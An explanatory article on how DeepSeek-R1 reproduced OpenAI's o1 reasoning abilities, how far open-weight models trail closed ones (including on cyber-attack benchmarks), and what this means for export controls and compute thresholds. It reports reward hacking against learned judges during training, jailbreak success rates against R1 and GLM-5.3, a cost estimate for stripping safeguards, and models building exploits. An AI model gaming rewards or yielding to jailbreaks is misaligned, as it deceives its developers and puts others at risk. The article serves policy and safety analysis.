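# The rapid open-weight replication of reasoning models, from OpenAI o1 to DeepSeek-R1

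## What did OpenAI's o1 introduce, and how did DeepSeek reproduce it?

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding. o1 was closed, so people could use it only through OpenAI's service or a licensed host. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model that anyone could download, run and alter, and published an account of how it had trained it.

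A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It does this using learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights has a copy of the model. Developers first set the weights through pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

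Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train an existing language model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to learn by predicting text, but the text consists of example answers that the developer has chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or whether a program passes its tests.

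Researchers had known since 2022 that prompting a model to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps toward an answer, improves its arithmetic and logic. OpenAI trained o1's chain of thought directly, using large-scale reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose as the finished model used more computation on each question. The charts of both trends use a logarithmic scale for computation, so steady gains required multiplying the computation rather than adding to it.

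The full o1 scored much higher than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME. With one attempt per question, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, the preview that users received that day scored 44.6%, and the full o1 scored 74.4%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained o1. The announcement mentions a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but does not name it or give the training questions, scoring rule or model size. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. R1 is therefore known to match o1's results, but it is not known whether DeepSeek used a similar method.

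### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, an experiment named R1-Zero and the finished R1. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could find by trial and error.

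Each training step used 32 questions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, 512 in all, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A program scored them. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 or 0; in coding, it ran the model's code against test cases. Using the tags correctly earned a separate format reward, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it could not check them reliably.

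A common alternative is to train a second neural network as a judge. DeepSeek did not use one for reasoning tasks because, over a long training run, the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek had seen this happen with a learned judge of helpfulness, whose scores kept rising during training while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell.

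The algorithm that turns rewards into changes of weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For the i-th answer, with reward rᵢ, the "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. If every answer earns the format reward, that reward cancels out and can be ignored. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so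 training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that questions just beyond a model's ability therefore contribute no signal.

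To keep training stable, GRPO caps how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. It also subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This network adds a lot of memory and compute, and it predicts poorly when the model may reverse itself a page later. GRPO uses the group average instead, without a second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, which suggests GRPO was more a convenience than a breakthrough.

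Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per question. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek highlighted one output in which the model reworked its solution after an "aha moment", and interpreted such passages as signs that the model was learning to reflect.

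Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, attribute part of the growth in length to a bias in GRPO. As they formulate it, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives. When they corrected this bias and a related one, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up. This criticism doesn't affect the rise in the AIME score, but it does mean that the length of R1-Zero's answers is poor evidence of deeper thought.

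### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek dealt with these faults in four stages and tested the model after each. The tests included IF-Eval, which measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions about form; AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general requests; and Aider-Polyglot, which measures how well the model edits code.

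| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Aider-Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 | First round of reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
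| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

For Dev1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples. Most of these began as answers from R1-Zero. The team kept the correct and legible ones, which human annotators and DeepSeek's chat model, V3, then rewrote in a conversational style. The resulting model followed instructions much better, but its AIME score dropped by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples.

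The first round of reinforcement learning recovered most of that. It followed R1-Zero's procedure but added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The IF-Eval score barely changed, as expected, since no reward depended on it.

DeepSeek then used the improved model as a source of data. It sampled several answers to each of a large set of questions, threw out the wrong and the unreadable ones, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and software work, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection. The largest gain came in code editing. (The same 800,000 samples later served to train DeepSeek's small distilled models.)

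The last round of training combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. The model's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points. DeepSeek calls the gains in coding and mathematics at this stage marginal, which is fair for the AIME but understates a 283-point rise in the model's Codeforces rating.

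R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical ability before the pipeline that produced R1. It scored 88.1% on the 2024 problems from China's national high-school mathematics olympiad, while the finished R1 scored 78.8%. The pipeline mainly made the model's output readable and the model more appealing to use.

### Why it could happen quickly

A little over four months separate the two releases. Some of the work behind R1, including GRPO, was done earlier, but the speed still needs explaining.

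OpenAI's announcement had removed the largest uncertainty by showing competitors that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept working as computation increased. OpenAI did not say which version worked, and DeepSeek spent effort on two that failed. Rewarding each step of the reasoning separately failed because it was hard to define a step, judge it and prevent reward hacking. DeepSeek also tried tree search of the kind that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but a text has too many possible continuations. A laboratory with no proof that success was possible might well have given up at that point. o1 probably saved DeepSeek a good deal of time, though this is an inference.

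DeepSeek also had a strong base model, V3, which it had released in December 2024. Its early experiments on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, failed because the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. A possible reason is that GRPO can learn very little when the base model rarely answers correctly. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%.

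Finally, answers in mathematics and coding are easy to check. DeepSeek's reasoning questions consisted of about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with some bug-fixing tasks. Nobody had to write example reasoning for them or grade the model's answers. DeepSeek concedes that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an unsolved problem for tasks that lack such a check, such as long-form writing.

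### Was the ability already in the base model?

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model gained in pre-training, then anyone with a good base model already has most of what a reasoning model needs. DeepSeek leans toward this view, concluding that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation will release it. DeepSeek adds that V3-Base was pre-trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, including some web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models.

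Liu and colleagues found that the "aha moment" was present before reinforcement learning. When they ran the base model, V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions, it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and proposals to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers containing self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

The most influential evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions on pass@k, a measure that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. On the 2024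 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. These results suggest that training makes a model more likely to use solution methods it already had, but causes it to lose some of the rare ones.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) repeats the obvious worry about lucky guesses on tasks with few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues addressed this worry reasonably well by manually checking the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 hard grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The pattern also held in coding, where a guess will not pass a set of tests.

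Scale is the more serious limit. Their main tests used models of up to 32 billion weights, not V3-Base and R1-Zero, and they left open whether much longer training would change the results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) accepts that this kind of training mostly strengthens paths the model already has, but notes that prolonged runs can add new ones.

Calling an ability "latent" tends to hide how little use it can be in practice. A model that is right once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. DeepSeek found that taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Making a rare success routine therefore changes what a user can do with the model.

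The underlying change can be small, as an experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) shows in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They let a base model with 4 billion weights write its own answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of training's gain on AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Sharpening the base model's own token probabilities did not recover the gain. The base model could carry out the reasoning, but at a few positions it needed a token other than the one it rated most likely.

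Whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities seems to depend on the difficulty of the training questions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so that they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Reinforcement learning did not increase the number of such problems that the models could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised the share of problems solved in 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. Training on much harder problems did not give the same benefit. The models also needed some exposure to a new setting during pre-training. Skills carried over when about 1% of the pre-training data came from that setting, but not at 0.1%.

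This explains much of the disagreement, since standard mathematics benchmarks test material that pre-training has already covered, but researchers still disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by combining simpler ones, while *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no new reasoning patterns, only better selection and refinement of old ones. Part of the disagreement is over whether a new combination of old steps counts as new.

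Learning from a teacher's solutions raises the limit of what a model can solve more dependably than reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues found that a small model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's outputs) solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues used far less teaching: in each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems at or just beyond a model's limit, gave it a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged.

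For R1, the claim that the ability was "largely latent" holds up reasonably well. V3-Base already solved AIME problems 15.6% of the time before training began, so reinforcement learning had something to amplify. The training was still not trivial, and not every base model would have worked. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, first in chess models and then in a math model, that models with longer pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it.

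Model size matters less than DeepSeek's early failures suggested. Liu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight Alibaba base model pre-trained heavily on mathematics, and trained it for 27 hours on eight graphics processors. The model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1-preview six months earlier.

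## How far behind are open-weight models, and what does that mean for the spread of dangerous capabilities?

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but trailed it in factual knowledge, science and code editing. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because using o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the two columns below come from different testers.

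| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | School and competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (%) | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |

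R1's leads in mathematics are too small to be meaningful, since the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A more serious concern is that R1 may have seen the questions in training, because they were public before V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but concedes that paraphrases could have remained. R1 still roughly matched o1 on the 2025 AIME, which is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

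The 17-point deficit on SimpleQA is not surprising, because models learn most of their facts in pre-training. DeepSeek's V3, built on the same base model as R1, scored only 24.9%.

### How long the match took

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives R1's lag as 130 days, measured from the release of o1-preview. But o1-preview scored only 44.6% on the 2024 AIME, so R1's counterpart in mathematics was the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, 46 days before R1.

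The shorter figure understates DeepSeek's lag. OpenAI's September announcement included scores for the full o1, so the company had a model of about that strength at least 130 days before R1 appeared. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and later press reports described the project as a forerunner of o1. Counting from the Reuters report gives a lag of about 14 months, although Q*'s reported ability was far below o1's.

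When R1 came out, it matched o1, which OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already announced a better successor, o3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025.

It is also unclear which date a measured lag applies to. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, which could be the lag in September 2024, when o1-preview was released, or in January 2025, when R1 was. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until they have matched it. For now, researchers can only measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

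### How quickly R1's abilities spread

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 samples from R1's pipeline. On the 2024 AIME, the four based on Alibaba's Qwen scored 28.9% (1.5 billion parameters), 55.5% (7 billion), 69.7% (14 billion) and 72.6% (32 billion). The two based on Meta's Llama scored 50.4% (8 billion) and 70.0% (70 billion).

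The 7-billion-parameter model beat o1-preview at mathematics four months after that model's release, and it was small enough to run on a good personal computer. However, it had much less knowledge than R1, scoring 49.1% on GPQA Diamond.

Independent groups reproduced the training method within days. TinyZero, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to train a 3-billion-weight base model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, and its developers put the cost at under $30. On 25 January 2025, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that a 7-billion-weight model trained on 8,000 mathematics problems scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code that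 DeepSeek had not released.

These projects showed that other groups could make R1's training method work on small models and narrow tasks, but none of them recreated R1. Repeating the full result would have required a base model as strong as V3-Base, but DeepSeek had released that model's weights too.

### What later measurements found

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much earlier closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones. In November 2024, before it had this index, it estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger gap for the period since January 2026.

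The fall from a year to three months partly reflects the change in method, and the rise from three months to four could easily be noise. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 158.2.

Raschka used a different combined index. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a shortage of chips in China cannot be the whole reason for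 the lag.

The lag is longer for cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in two ways.

The first test consisted of 70 tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months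 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The difference between short and long tasks probably matters more than the average gap. In a long attack, one wrong step can cause every step that depends on it to fail. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of security than to reliability over long operations and recovery from setbacks. AISI is more cautious, because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a plan.

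The choice of benchmark affects the measured lag in other ways. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so no single set can compare models fairly over several years. Once the leading closed models score near 100% on an old benchmark, an open-weight model can match their scores without being as capable. Lags also tend to be longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. The lag can also be overstated, because a model can be the first to pass a threshold partly by luck, and closed models have more chances to do so because testers usually run more of them.

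All these figures leave out closed models that only their developers can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as OpenAI had with o1. The published lags are therefore best read as the time between two public releases, which is a lower limit on how far open-weight developers trail the best work inside the leading laboratories.

### Have open-weight models matched the cyber jump of April 2026?

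In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The model was therefore a good test of whether the usual lag between frontier and open-weight models would hold after an unusually large advance.

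By July, open-weight models had not caught up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

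However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the same result would not follow on a well-run network.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowed the gap sharply. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. According to figures relayed in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and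 Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but others found something similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

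On broader tests, GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a worse result than theirs but the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, those models date from early 2026, before the jump.

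An open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about four months, but probably not at carrying out whole attacks. The large advance in April did not add much to the time an open-weight model needed to catch up at building exploits.

Developers can also deliberately limit the dangerous skills of an open-weight model. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write exploits unusually frank for a product launch. Removing the material could be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model lacks some of the skill. But Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, whose weights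 were already public, and a determined user might be able to train the missing skill back in.

### How much time defenders get

AISI calls the lag preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. For exploit building, Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of about four months. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

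Defenders have less usable time than the full lag, because after finding a flaw they still have to write a fix, publish it and get it installed. The Firefox experiments show that publishing a fix can help an attacker who has a capable model, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. Organisations that install updates late benefit less from a four-month lead, and defenders get no preparation time from a closed model that its developer shares with nobody.

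Cost matters too. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and so may accept a low success rate.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A lag of four to seven months in hacking is not evidence of the same lag in other areas, such as help with biological weapons.

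### What a release makes permanent

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, because anyone can keep a copy, share it and run it on a private machine. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often undo with a little further training.

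DeepSeek's safety report on R1 shows how much a model's safety can depend on the developer's service. On that service, a filter checks conversations for suspicious keywords and sends the flagged ones to V3, which decides whether to retract the answer. DeepSeek put 1,120 risky questions to R1 with and without the filter. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the share of answers that DeepSeek's automated judge rated unsafe.

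| Model | Direct questions (%) | With jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek describes the unfiltered model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the figures for OpenAI's models include any filters OpenAI applied. But unfiltered V3 gave unsafe answers only 36.4% of the time under the same jailbreaks, so DeepSeek's reasoning training may have made the model easier to manipulate.

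DeepSeek also acknowledges that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable and that further training could remove R1's protections. DeepSeek ran at least part of its safety comparison after releasing R1, since the comparison includes a rival model that did not exist until February 2025. If the results had been alarming, DeepSeek could have changed its own service but not the copies people had already downloaded.

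Later open-weight models have not been much harder to misuse. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Vonk estimates that removing those safeguards costs about $1,200.

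Government testing can warn people about such models, but it can't lead to a recall once the weights are out. CAISI assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, drawing on its own tests and on Z.ai's reported results. The joint test of Kimi K3 was better timed because the agencies published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when a bad result could still have changed the decision.

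### What open weights are good for

Open-weight models remain available after release, which makes misuse hard to stop but is also one of their main attractions. A hospital or government office can run a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. The only expense of running it is the computation. Fasano and colleagues accept that the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders test their own systems.

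Open weights also help research. AISI uses them for some of its safety work, and DeepSeek's release of V3-Base let Liu and colleagues show that the model already wrote "aha" passages before reinforcement learning, which outsiders cannot check for o1.

R1 itself may have mattered less in practice than its scores suggested. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is surely an exaggeration if taken literally. But DeepSeek says that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. These limits also made R1 poor at hacking, since breaking into a network takes many steps with many tools.

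Cloutier and colleagues contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they say can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. The same coding skill lets GLM-5.3 build exploits and Kimi K3 break into a simulated company network.

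## Does R1 show that export controls and compute thresholds fail?

Export controls and training-compute thresholds both rest on the assumption that building the most capable AI models takes a great deal of computation. Export controls limit which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips, while compute thresholds place legal duties on a developer once a training run passes a set amount of computation. R1 seemed to undermine both policies because a Chinese company under American export controls had matched o1 and reported spending very little to do it.

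### What R1 cost

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips made by the American company Nvidia. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This figure is believable, given that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of M1, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, MiniMax.

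But the $294,000 covers only turning an existing base model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million, for V3. Nearly all of that went to pre-training, which ran on 2,048 H800s for a little under two months. R1 shares V3's base model but not the last 5,000 chip-hours of V3's training, so all the training behind R1 took about 2.93 million chip-hours, or $5.9 million, of which the reasoning stages made up 5%.

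*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's reported figure, which some people had doubted. That was still little compute by the standards of the time. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the superior H100 chip and performed no better than V3.

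*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, argues that even this was roughly on trend. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. He says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. By that estimate, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and he estimates that this would halve the cost again, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal.

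The $5.9 million also leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. The V3 report excludes earlier research and test runs, and Gregory Allen, in testimony to a US House committee, put the number of preliminary experiments in the hundreds. The figure also omits staff, data and the purchase of the chips. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price per chip, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $41 million. The $5.9 million is best read as what someone who already knew what works would pay to repeat the successful run on rented chips.

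### Why R1 fell below the legal thresholds

A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of active weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For each token, a model performs about two operations per active weight to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each weight should change. For V3's base model, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

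where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. If the chips worked at the same rate during the reasoning stages, those added about 0.2 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is a little higher, at 4.0 × 10²⁴.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks. President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. SB 53, a California law passed later that year, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. R1's training used about a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the two American ones.

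A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because training becomes more efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that, over 12 years, better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP when it first appears would, about 13 months later, need only as much as V3 used. One that first needs 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to that level in a little over three years.

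A law that counts only training computation also misses the computation a model uses when it answers, which can improve its performance. Ord (2025) suggests a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*: using ten times as much computation on a task improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training computation. By this rule, a model with V3's pre-training would need about 5 times its usual computation per task to perform like a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 130 times to perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The rule is crude, because it works best for tasks with checkable answers and many methods stop improving beyond some amount of computation. But o1's rising scores on mathematics came partly from using more computation per task.

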